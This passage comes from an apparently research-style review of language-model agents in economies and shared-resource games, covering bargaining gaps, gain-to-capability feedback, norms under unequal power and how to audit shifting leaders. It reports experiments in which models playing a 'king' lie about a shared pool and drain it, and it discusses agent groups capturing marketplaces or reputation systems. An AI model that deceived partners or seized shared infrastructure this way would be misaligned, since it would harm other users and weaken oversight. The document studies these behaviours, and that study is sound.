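People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as people with Opus did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A sample this small could easily miss a real preference, so it doesn't show that people can't tell the difference.

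In the rank cycle of Foley and colleagues, a bully falls because visitors learn from bad payoffs and go elsewhere. If losers don't notice their losses, this mechanism fails. Someone who pays $2.45 too much and thinks the deal fair has no reason to avoid the seller. The same ignorance could slow the growth of a better product, since customers who can't see its advantage have less reason to switch to it.

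Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar differences among older models. Their agents bargained over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. To estimate the effect of a mismatch, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared it with three weaker models.

Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. Weak buyers paid a strong seller about 2% more than a strong buyer did. The 9.5% is a drop in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

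More recently, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 business contract negotiations between AI agents over how much a buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it made an average profit of $931. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini made $680. The stronger model held out longer as a seller and kept about 65% of the joint profit, compared with 48% for the weaker one.

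Capability also helped agents avoid mistakes. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. An agent can therefore gain from greater capability without taking anything from its partner.

### When the stronger model doesn't win

A higher capability rank didn't always bring a larger share. Liang and Xu also paired the leading models of three companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the joint profit against the other two. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% in the same role. The researchers don't know which differences in training caused this.

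The agents' instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Each agent's prompt contained a discount factor, which set how much value a profit lost with each round of bargaining. At a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 agreed in round three counts as $81. At 0.4 it counts as $16, so the agent has reason to settle early. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when only the buyer was patient (had the higher factor) and 26% when only the seller was. That is a difference of about 40 percentage points, while swapping the two models made a difference of about 17.

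According to Liang and Xu, patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the profit, but all the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The negotiations were also between copies of the same model, so neither side could be more capable. The comparison of 40 points with 17 is a better guide to what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one.

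In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices. The two results are compatible, because an agent's discount factor affects how much it loses by waiting, which an instruction about style doesn't change. Both sides in the contract study also knew each other's discount factors.

An owner can change an agent's discount factor without spending anything, whatever the agent has won before, and a rival can do the same with its own agent. The resulting advantage is a form of power, but it doesn't come from past gains. These experiments show what happens when one side already has a better model or better settings, but not how it got them.

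### The argument for a loop

Several recent papers argue that an AI system's gains make it more capable. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of a "dangerous feedback loop" in which wealth buys better agents, which then bring in more wealth. They expect the speed of AI negotiation to worsen this, because small advantages add up over many more deals than people could make.

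*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as one form of *substrate capture*. The substrate is everything through which agents interact, such as marketplaces, communication networks and directories of tools. A group of agents captures it by gaining enough influence over it to protect and extend that influence. For example, they could shape the rules or reputation scores that every newcomer has to rely on.

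The argument is plausible, but these two papers have little evidence for its crucial step, that better deals make agents more capable. Both cite the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which tested only whether capable agents get better deals. Reid and colleagues describe the rest of the loop as an extrapolation and note that agents have not yet captured their infrastructure at scale.

The question is difficult partly because "an AI system" can mean a single agent in use, a line of products or the company that develops them, and each can gain without the others gaining. When Opus got a better price than Haiku, the extra money went to the employee Opus represented. Anthropic had developed both models, so in an ordinary market it would have collected fees from both sides.

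### The agent in use

An AI agent usually runs on a model with fixed *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Winning a negotiation doesn't change them, but the agent's owner can spend the winnings on a better model, more computing time or more copies of the agent. The agent may also build up a memory and a reputation.

The simplest way for an AI system's gains to make it more capable is for its owner to spend them on a better model. Project Deal had 186 deals among 69 people, so the average participant took part in 5.4 deals, as buyer or seller. At an advantage of about $2.50 per deal, the better model would have been worth about $14 to its user, plus whatever the user gained from the extra deals. For a loop to start, these gains must cover the extra cost of the better model, and the owner must choose to spend them on it. Rivals must also be unable to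 afford the same upgrade, because the advantage disappears once everyone buys it.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that companies already charge more for stronger reasoning and faster responses. They also note that once the benefits of paying more level off, a cheaper version may be good enough for most uses. Money may therefore matter most where performance keeps improving with price.

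More computing time doesn't necessarily bring a larger share either. Liang and Xu varied how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did in a negotiation. More reasoning led to faster agreements but had no clear effect on how the two sides divided the profit. But both sides seem to have had the same setting, so giving extra reasoning to only one of them could lead to a different split.

An owner can also run more agents. According to Sharp and colleagues, this can improve results on complex tasks, especially hard ones, because the agents can try several approaches at once. But very similar agents duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows, so an owner who only buys more copies may soon gain little from each new one.

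A larger budget can make an agent perform worse. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with more to spend bargained less hard, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Some agents revealed a large budget and then paid more than the listed retail price. An owner who uses winnings to raise an agent's spending limit could therefore weaken its bargaining.

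Reputation is a more promising route, because it builds up as an agent is used, without anyone having to reinvest. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents with a record of useful work to attract more business and charge higher prices. Reid and colleagues describe how this could become *reputation capture*, where agents with good records get more work and so improve their records further, regardless of how good their work now is.

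This would be endogenous power without any increase in capability. It would also be vulnerable to fraud, because one agent could register under many identities and have them recommend each other. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. A high score on such a network may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent has performed.

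### Influence among identical agents

One experiment suggests how feedback can work through attention. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) had groups of 8 to 512 agents work together on tasks such as coding and planning. All agents in a group used the same model, prompt and tools. The researchers recorded more than 1.5 million interactions and tracked which earlier statements agents chose to develop, revise or dispute.

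Statements that had already attracted a response were more likely to attract another. The researchers describe this with a formula in which the probability that agents choose a statement is proportional to

*x*^β

where *x* is the number of responses it already has and β is the strength of the feedback. If β is 0, past responses make no difference. If β is 1, a statement with ten responses is ten times as likely to attract the next one as a statement with one response. At β = 0.5, it is about three times as likely.

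In larger groups, the estimated feedback was stronger and activity was more concentrated. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the participating agents accounted for about 34% of the activity. Venkatesh and Cui call these agents "intellectual elites". The group kept returning to statements they had made, but they weren't more capable than the other agents.

The pattern fits a loop in which past attention attracts future attention, but it doesn't prove one, because some statements may have attracted more responses throughout simply by being more useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add false early responses to randomly chosen statements and see whether those statements then attract more real responses than the others.

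### The product line

A product line can improve even though each released model is fixed, because the developer can use what it earns and learns to train a successor. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a company with many users collects data that others don't have, trains better agents with it, attracts more users and collects more data. Smaller rivals may be unable to match this.

The loop depends directly on how many people use the product, rather than on how often its agents win. A developer can learn as much from a lost negotiation as from a successful one, perhaps more. Winning contributes to the loop mainly if it attracts customers, and Project Deal suggests that customers may not notice it.

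Customer data is also only one source of improvement. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' ability to training inside the companies that develop them, especially on tasks where a program can check the answer. This is one reason agents have improved so quickly at writing software. A developer that can pay for the computing power can do this training without earlier success in the market.

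The losing side can also use the next model. If the owner of a weak agent switches to the winning product, that product becomes more popular, but the original winner loses its advantage. Feedback can therefore be strong for the product line even when there is none among the people or companies that use it.

### The developer

The most direct way for developers to turn gains into a more capable system is through money, since revenue can pay for the computing power that trains the next model. According to Sharp and colleagues, only a few major technology companies can afford the very large investments needed to train the underlying models. But this money doesn't have to come from past profits.

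This counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which a developer reinvests its profits. Investors can give a company with no profits the means to compete with one that has been winning for years. But a company whose revenue is growing fast can presumably raise money more easily than one whose revenue isn't, so gains can feed back through investors' expectations even if the company never makes a profit. This feedback could also reverse quickly, because a developer that depends on new investment may lose its funding as soon as its growth disappoints investors.

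Rivals that catch up are another reason to doubt a runaway loop. Some developers let anyone download their models. If these models are only slightly behind the leading ones, their users can match what the leaders could do a short time before, without past gains of their own.

Sharp and colleagues similarly suggest that cheap, widely available agents could let small companies do work that once required many employees. They add that downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power and expertise to use it well, so richer users can still have an advantage.

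To tell whether the leading agents are extending their lead, researchers would need to track the gap between them and their rivals over time. Only a growing gap would suggest that past gains are increasing the leaders' capabilities faster than rivals can catch up. A constant gap could still matter, because an agent that is always a few months ahead may keep winning most of its negotiations.

### When capability feeds itself

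AI systems can also speed up AI research. If a company's models write code and run experiments for the next generation, they help make that generation more capable, even without any gains from customers or rivals. A developer could keep such a model private, win no contracts with it and still develop more capable systems than its competitors.

The two loops can reinforce each other, since revenue pays for the computers that run the research. But a sudden loss of customers would weaken the revenue loop, while a developer with enough computing power could continue its research for some time.

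Faster research also doesn't automatically increase a leader's power over its rivals. Suppose two developers start with capabilities of 110 and 100 on some scale, and both improve by 50% a year. After three years they reach about 371 and 338, and the leader is still 10% ahead.

Now suppose each point of capability adds half a percentage point to a developer's yearly rate of improvement. The leader improves by 55% in the first year and its rival by 50%, and both rates rise as they advance. After three years they are at about 815 and 607, and the lead has grown from 10% to 34%. Both developers become much more capable in either case, but the relative lead grows only if being ahead also makes a developer improve at a faster rate.

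### A monopoly without feedback

When one agent ends up with almost everything, its wealth didn't necessarily make it stronger, as an experiment with AI agents shows. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) set up a betting market for three agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and differed only in how accurately they could observe the event they were betting on.

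One agent always saw the correct signal, another saw a wrong signal 10% of the time, and the third saw a wrong signal 25% of the time. In each round, the agents divided their wealth into bets on the possible outcomes. All the bets went into a pool, which the agents shared in proportion to how much each had bet on the actual outcome.

Qian measures an agent's information in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms. The three signals provided 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 nats. If agents bet according to their beliefs, the difference in information between two agents equals the average difference in the growth rates of their wealth. The market odds affect both agents equally, so they cancel out.

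The difference between the two best-informed agents was 0.325 nats per round, which adds up to 13 nats over 40 rounds. If they start with equal wealth, the best-informed agent can therefore expect to finish *e*^13, or about 440,000, times as rich as the next one.

Most of this lead comes from a few rounds. When the less accurate signal is correct, its agent has put 90% of its wealth on the correct signal value, while the best-informed agent has put 100% on it. The leader's relative wealth then grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. When the less accurate signal is wrong, its agent has put only 10% on the correct value, and the leader's relative wealth grows tenfold. In 40 rounds, one would expect 36 correct signals and four wrong ones:

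(1/0.9)^36 × 10^4 ≈ 440,000

The results matched this prediction of near-total concentration. The best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. In four of them, the better informed of the other two agents also finished wealthier than the third.

But wealth never improved any agent's signal. The best-informed agent had the same advantage in the last round as in the first, so its power was exogenous throughout. Its wealth grew because it kept applying that advantage to a larger sum.

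Suppose the two best-informed agents had swapped their wealth after 20 rounds, when the one with the perfect signal would typically have been about 665 times as rich as the other. On average, the agent with the perfect signal would have caught up by round 40 and then pulled ahead again. In a market with strong feedback from wealth to capability, the other agent could have used its new wealth to buy a better signal and keep its lead.

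Agents with identical information also finished with unequal wealth in another of Qian's markets. Small differences in betting could produce this, since their effects compound too. An agent that puts 2% more on the correct outcome each round than an equally informed agent ends up 2.2 times as rich after 40 rounds. Chance can have a similar effect, as in the yard-sale model.

An agent can therefore hold a large share of wealth, have a long winning streak or widen its lead even if its power is fixed. Past gains can also correlate with present capability when power is fixed, because an agent that was better from the start will have earned more and will probably still be better.

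### A test for feedback

Project Deal gave people a stronger or weaker model at random and then measured their gains. To test whether gains in turn make agents more capable, researchers would change agents' gains at random and then measure their capability.

Researchers could start with many identical agents whose owners are free to spend what the agents earn. After a period of trading, a lottery would add money to some accounts and take it from others. The owners would then carry on as usual for long enough to buy upgrades or build up a record. If past gains make agents stronger, the agents that received money should perform better than those that lost it. Because the lottery was random, earlier differences in ability couldn't explain the result.

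Performance would have to be measured against the same opponents for everyone, and under several conditions:

- **With whatever each agent has acquired.** This shows whether gains have increased its power.
- **With equal budgets and computing time.** Any advantage that remains must come from something else, such as better memory or a better model.
- **With identities hidden.** If an advantage disappears, it came from reputation.

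A positive result wouldn't prove that a lead must grow. Suppose every extra dollar an agent earns in one month leads to *k* extra dollars the next. If *k* is 0.2, a windfall of $100 leads to another $20, then $4, and so on, adding a total of $25 to the original $100. The effect is real but soon fades. If *k* is 1.1, the windfall leads to another $110, then $121, and the monthly gains keep growing until something stops them. The test should therefore measure how strong the feedback is as well as whether it exists.

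Qian's market would be a convenient place to start because the value of information in it is known exactly. Researchers could let agents spend their winnings on more accurate signals, then swap some agents' wealth halfway through. They could vary the price of accuracy to find the price at which the swap permanently changes which agents lead.

Developers are harder to study because nobody can randomly reassign their revenue. A public programme that awarded computing time by lottery would come close to doing so. Researchers could compare the later models of winners and losers, and check whether winning attracted private investment. Without a lottery, they could look for sudden gains or losses unrelated to the quality of a company's models, although such cases always provide weaker evidence.

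### Which kind of power to assume

Until such tests exist, modelers have to choose between exogenous and endogenous power based on what an agent can do with its gains and how soon.

| Situation | Suitable assumption |
|---|---|
| An agent has fixed weights and its owner keeps the winnings | Exogenous power |
| A public record of past success brings an agent more work | Endogenous power, through reputation |
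| An owner spends winnings on upgrades that rivals can't afford | Endogenous power, through resources |
| Rivals can soon buy or download an equally good model | Exogenous power for short periods, with a lead that later fades |
| Investors pay for most of a developer's computing power | Partly endogenous power, depending on how far investors reward past gains |
| A developer's models speed up its own research | Capability that grows by itself, separately from any gains |

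An agent can belong in more than one row. A trading agent might have a fixed advantage from its underlying AI model and a growing one from its reputation. A formal model of such an agent should include both, because a rank based only on past payoffs would leave out the fixed advantage.

Whether gains make an AI system more capable depends as much on the timescale as on the type of system. Programs that meet every second could complete a rank cycle within days, but developers are unlikely to turn the gains into a new model that quickly. A cycle that fast would have to result from changes in reputation, memory or computing time. Over several years, new models arrive repeatedly, and a simulation that kept each agent's capability fixed would leave out the change most likely to decide who leads.

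## Whether norms can hold among AI agents of unequal power

In the changing-rank model, the host-guest norm survives even though every agent's power rises and falls. The model's agents are simple learners without foresight. Agents built on language models can remember particular partners and anticipate their behavior, which might help them keep a norm but might also lead them to abandon it as soon as they expect another agent to break it.

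### Conventions among equals

Language models of equal power can settle on a convention without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a *naming game*, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

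Matches were rare at first, but with three of the four models tested, the whole population used the same name by round 15. The least advanced model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

When choosing between two names, agents that showed no preference on their first move still tended to settle on a particular one as a group. The preference appeared by an agent's third interaction, once agents had different histories to react to. Testing one agent alone would therefore not reveal which norm a population will adopt.

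The researchers then added agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B (about one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. With Llama-3.1-70B, the population abandoned the less favoured name without any such agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was 25%.

A norm can thus fall even when all agents have equal power. The committed agents lose 50 points each time they meet an agent who follows the norm, and they have influence only because they never adjust. Random pairing also forces the others to keep meeting them. If agents could avoid partners with whom they lose points, it might take a larger minority to overturn the norm, but Ashery and colleagues didn't test this.

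The naming game is an easy case because a match benefits both sides equally, so no agent has a reason to resist a particular name. In the hawk-dove game, every convention favours one side.

### Sharing a resource

A shared resource adds a conflict of interest, since each agent gains by taking more but all lose if it runs out. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most GovSim groups failed to preserve the resource.

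Newer models are better at preserving a shared resource, but only while there is enough for everyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve that refilled over time. Each agent had instructions to maintain its own electricity supply, and the agents couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 21% above it, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds.

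Written rules have a similar limit. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents sharing a fishery wrote laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 75% with laws and 52.5% without them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. When the fishery couldn't feed everyone, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without them.

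### A boss or a king

All these agents had equal rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent more rights than the others in SovSim, a simulation adapted from an experiment with people.

Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The group can therefore take $60 per round, or $15 each, indefinitely. Each agent's payoff in a round is

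amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

Taking one more dollar gains an agent about 8 cents in that round and costs each of the other three 25 cents.

The simulation has four versions:

- **Equals.** All four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and can then take up to $30.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, again with a limit of $30 each. The king can then take everything that remains.
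- **King with false reports.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can lie about it.

Even a selfish king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king that takes all of it gets a payoff of 28, and the pool is gone. A king that takes $24 gets 23, and the pool returns to $120. If the peasants keep taking the same amount, a king that takes $24 every round gets a total of 276 over 12 rounds.

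Most kings did not hold back. The table shows in how many of five runs the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King with false reports | Average rounds survived under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
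| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Ten of the eleven models preserved the pool in every run among equals, but seven failed in every run under a king. A newer model wasn't necessarily safer, since GPT-4o survived every run under a king and GPT-5 survived none.

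A boss, like a king, moves last and sees what the others took, but can take only a limited amount. This limit helped the pool last much longer. GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B survived every run under a boss. In a closer analysis of six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king.

Letting kings lie did less additional damage. Kings from those six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, which made payoffs more unequal but didn't clearly make the pool run out sooner.

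### How the pool ran out

Across the eleven models, the larger the share of the remaining pool the leader took, the less time the pool tended to last (correlation −0.86). The game itself produces much of this relationship, because a leader that takes more leaves less to double. The share is also averaged over the rounds played, so a leader that takes everything in round one scores 100%, with no later rounds to lower the figure. The correlation supports the view that leaders caused most collapses, but it doesn't explain why they took so much.

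In one run, GPT-4o-mini as king compared payoffs for only that round in its written reasoning, then took $72 of the remaining $78. It worked out a sustainable amount correctly every time in a separate test with 50 questions, but it didn't apply this knowledge as king.

In other runs the norm failed before the king had done anything. The king's power alone made restraint look pointless to peasants run by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. They reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. Every o4-mini peasant took more than its equal share of the sustainable amount in every round.

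With Gemini-3.1-Flash, a restrained leader made up for greedy followers. The peasants also took more than an equal share in every round, but the king did so in only one of 12 rounds, and the pool survived.

GPT-4o's restraint depended on there being more rounds to play. Its king typically took about $15 per round until the last one, when it took about $75. The prompts stated how many rounds remained, and the king explained that sustainability no longer mattered. A population with no known final round might therefore keep a norm longer.

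Words such as "king" and "peasant" might have encouraged the agents to play a part, but the results barely changed when the study replaced them with neutral names for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The small number of runs is a more serious limitation, because a model that preserved the pool only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of surviving all five. The main runs also used settings that remove most of the randomness from a model's answers. With more randomness, GPT-4o survived four of five runs under a king.

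In SovSim, the king's power is exogenous, so the king keeps it even after ruining the pool. The peasants can't leave, talk to each other or punish anyone. Their position resembles that of weak agents in the hawk-dove model with fixed ranks and random meetings, where the convention also collapsed once the gains from fighting were large enough. SovSim is therefore strong evidence that power endangers a norm when weaker agents can't escape it, but it doesn't test power that can shift between agents.

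### When more capable agents overload a resource

Making agents more capable doesn't reliably protect a shared resource, even when no agent has special rights. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The resource was overloaded if too many tried at once. The agents didn't know its capacity or how many agents there were.

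Johnson calls a population more sophisticated if its agents run on different models, adjust by trial and error, or form groups that behave alike. Sophisticated populations caused more overloads than agents that tossed a weighted coin when there was room for less than about half the agents. Populations of different models that adjusted by trial and error caused almost no overloads once there was room for more than about 60% of the agents.

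Johnson helped the coin-tossers by setting their chance of trying so that average demand matched capacity. With room for two agents, each tried with a probability of 2/7, which by the binomial formula gives an overload in 32% of rounds. With room for five, the figure is 36%. Scarcity affects their performance far less than it affects that of the sophisticated agents.

Forming groups reduced overloads when room was scarce. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one loner, which made it less likely that all of them would try at the same time. With room for two agents, this cut overloads by about 12 percentage points. When there was plenty of room, the same split left some of it unused.

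Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's forecast won 84% of the time, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But the scoring rule also gives a point to agents that stay away from an overloaded resource. Using the resource could have won in at most 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine tenths of these wins came from avoiding the crowd, which is different from gaining at others' expense.

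### Norms in a hierarchy that moves

A model of human societies covers the missing case, in which power changes with the outcome of fights. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) simulates groups whose members first choose whether to contribute to a common product and then fight over their shares. The member with the higher power score wins a fight 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's share and gains one point, while the loser drops one point.

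The norm is to contribute. Members can *internalise* it, which means that they value following it for its own sake. Each has a trait η between 0 and 1, and chooses whichever action gives more of

(1 − η) × *F* × material payoff + η × value of following the norm

*F* is low for members with low scores because they expect to lose what they gain. Members care only about material payoffs if η = 0 and only about the norm if η = 1. Those who accumulate more have more descendants, who inherit η with occasional random changes.

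When scores can rise without limit, early winners keep winning. In groups of eight, about half the members contribute and the other half benefit without contributing. Positions become fixed, and hardly any agents internalise the norm.

When scores can't go below zero or above the group size, members move up and down. Contributions then vary between about 70% and 90%, and η rises to about 0.4 on average. Lozano and colleagues attribute this to mobility, since most members are weak at some point and contribute while they are. They also let scores fade over time. In groups of eight, faster fading led to more cooperation, and almost everyone contributed once scores lost half their value each round.

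Cooperation is weakest when scores have no limit, which is also when feedback from winning to power is strongest, so these results don't show that the feedback helps cooperation. Norms hold better when past wins stop adding to power, much as equality was easier to maintain when the incumbency parameter was low. The limit on scores also leaves many members tied at the top or bottom, and chance decides fights between tied members.

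Group size also matters. With 24 members and limited scores, contributions fell back towards 50% in each generation, and members internalised the norm less. With fading scores, large groups cooperated at a high rate without internalising the norm much, because most members had similar scores and won about half their fights.

Even when agents in this model cooperate, stronger members still rob weaker ones. But the model suggests a route to stable norms that the simple learners of Foley and colleagues lack. A developer could train agents to follow a norm even when breaking it would benefit them. However, if owners can choose agents that break norms for profit, competition could remove the trained preference, as it does in the model when scores are unlimited.

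### What carries over to AI agents

As in the changing-rank model, a norm can outlast a change of leader if agents can recognise an aggressor and leave it. In SovSim, peasants that expected the king to take everything grabbed what they could. They might have left instead if they had had somewhere else to go.

Leaving weakens an aggressor only if the aggressor needs the agents that leave. A host in the hawk-dove model earns something from every visitor, but a king in SovSim lives off the pool. If all the peasants left, the king could take $60 a round indefinitely without sharing it. Adding an exit to SovSim would therefore protect the peasants, but it would restrain the king only if the king depended on them, for example because their work refilled the pool.

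Language models may also be poor at recognising which partners to avoid. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation between models and finds that information about a partner's reputation works much less well than repeated play with the same partner. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent also failed to notice their disadvantage.

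Voting out an aggressor could be harder than moving away from it. In the main runs of Rehm's fishery, agents often proposed laws that would expel a member, but only 1.6% passed when a preview named who would go. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when it named someone to be removed at once and 55% when removal came later. These laws were meant to reduce the number of agents to feed, so agents might be more willing to expel an aggressor. But expulsion would still need a majority, whereas any agent can leave on its own.

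With one agent as dictator, every proposal to expel an agent took effect. Yet only 15% of runs under severe scarcity finished without any agent starving, which wasn't clearly better than the 2.5% under majority voting. A reserve of 100 units that agents could redistribute raised the figure to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions.

### An experiment that would test the whole mechanism

No experiment with language models appears to combine partner choice with rank earned from past payoffs, although new work comes out so often that one may exist. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Eight agents start with $1 each and can pay 5 cents per partner to give every partner 10 cents. After each round they can keep, drop or add some connections, and their money carries over. But wealth doesn't help an agent win anything from the others, and it matters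 only when an agent becomes too poor to pay.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related case, in which 18 agents can move between communities as their relationships change. Some agents gain authority, measured by how often others adopt their proposals. Accumulated gains did not reliably predict authority, but making many proposals did, partly because under this measure an agent that proposes more has more chances to gain authority.

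Many experiments also give every agent the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this on purpose, because differences in capability might themselves lead to leadership or exploitation. This makes sense when researchers want to isolate another factor, but it excludes one of the main ways real agents are likely to differ.

Researchers could test this directly by having 20 language-model agents play the hawk-dove game of Foley and colleagues, with neutral names for the actions and a payoff of 0.6 for winning a fight. They would compare the same four conditions, in which partners are either random or chosen and ranks are either fixed or based on recent payoffs. As a control, they would also run the game with a payoff of only 0.3 for winning a fight, so that no agent gains by fighting a hawk.

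Agents in some groups would rely only on their own memories, while those in others could see a public record of how each host had behaved. Halfway through, the researchers would swap the ranks of randomly chosen strong and weak agents. If the norm persists after the swap, it doesn't depend on which agents lead.

To measure recognition, the experiment could adapt a score from *SODE* (2026), which subtracts an agent's rate of cooperation with exploitative partners from its rate with generous ones. Here the researchers would compare how often agents return to hosts that yielded and to hosts that fought. The condition with partner choice and earned ranks could then end in several ways:

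| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Leaders change and most agents keep the norm | Visitors recognise aggressors and leave them |
| One popular host stays on top and keeps yielding | The host expects that fighting would drive visitors away |
| One host stays on top and fights | Visitors don't recognise the aggressor, or don't act on what they know |
| Most hosts fight | Agents overestimate their strength, since a host that expects to lose does better to yield |

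Five runs per condition would be too few. If the norm survived in all 30 runs of a condition, a true survival rate below about 90% would be unlikely. Each agent makes three decisions per round (whom to visit, how to act there and how to treat a visitor), so a run of 300 rounds needs about 18,000 decisions, and 30 runs of each of the four main conditions need about 2.2 million. That is practical with small models, and researchers could repeat the most informative condition with larger ones.

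Once the results for identical agents are clear, the researchers could assign stronger and weaker models at random. They could test whether a more capable agent keeps its lead by fighting better, choosing hosts better or yielding at the right times.

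## How to oversee a population whose leaders keep changing

An overseer of real agents may get only occasional snapshots, whereas researchers who run a simulation can record every round. From one snapshot, the overseer can't tell whether a leader is about to fall or will stay on top for years. A series of snapshots can be just as misleading if the interval between them is wrong.

### When to audit

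Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, take turns leading a marketplace for three weeks each, so a full cycle lasts 12 weeks. An auditor who visits in week 1 and every 12 weeks after that will find A in the lead every time. The auditor will probably conclude that A always leads, and more visits on the same schedule will reinforce that mistake.

An auditor who comes every five weeks gets a different picture:

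| Week of visit | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | A | B | D | B | C | A |

The overseer sees three leaders in the first three visits and all four by the fifth. Because 5 and 12 have no common factor greater than 1, 12 visits fall once in each week of the cycle, so the overseer sees each agent lead three times.

Quarterly visits, 13 weeks apart, mislead in another way. The auditor finds A in the lead on three visits in a row, then B on three, then C. Each agent seems to stay on top for about nine months, but it leads for only three weeks at a time.

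Visits will catch every leader if the gap between them is shorter than the shortest spell in the lead. Visits every two weeks would be enough here, but an overseer won't usually know the length of a spell in advance, so random timing is safer. With random visits, the chance that the next three all find the same leader as the first is only 1 in 64. It is also harder for an agent's owner to prepare for them.

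A complete, time-stamped record of transactions is better still, because an auditor can use it to reconstruct the sequence of leaders in one visit. Even this won't reveal a cycle longer than the record, like the slowest ones Foley and colleagues simulated. But it can show that a leader is steadily losing partners and so may be in decline, even if it has led throughout.

### Measures that separate the cases

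The most direct measure is how far the ranking at one time predicts the ranking later. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 if the order is the same at both times and −1 if it is exactly reversed. For *n* agents without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

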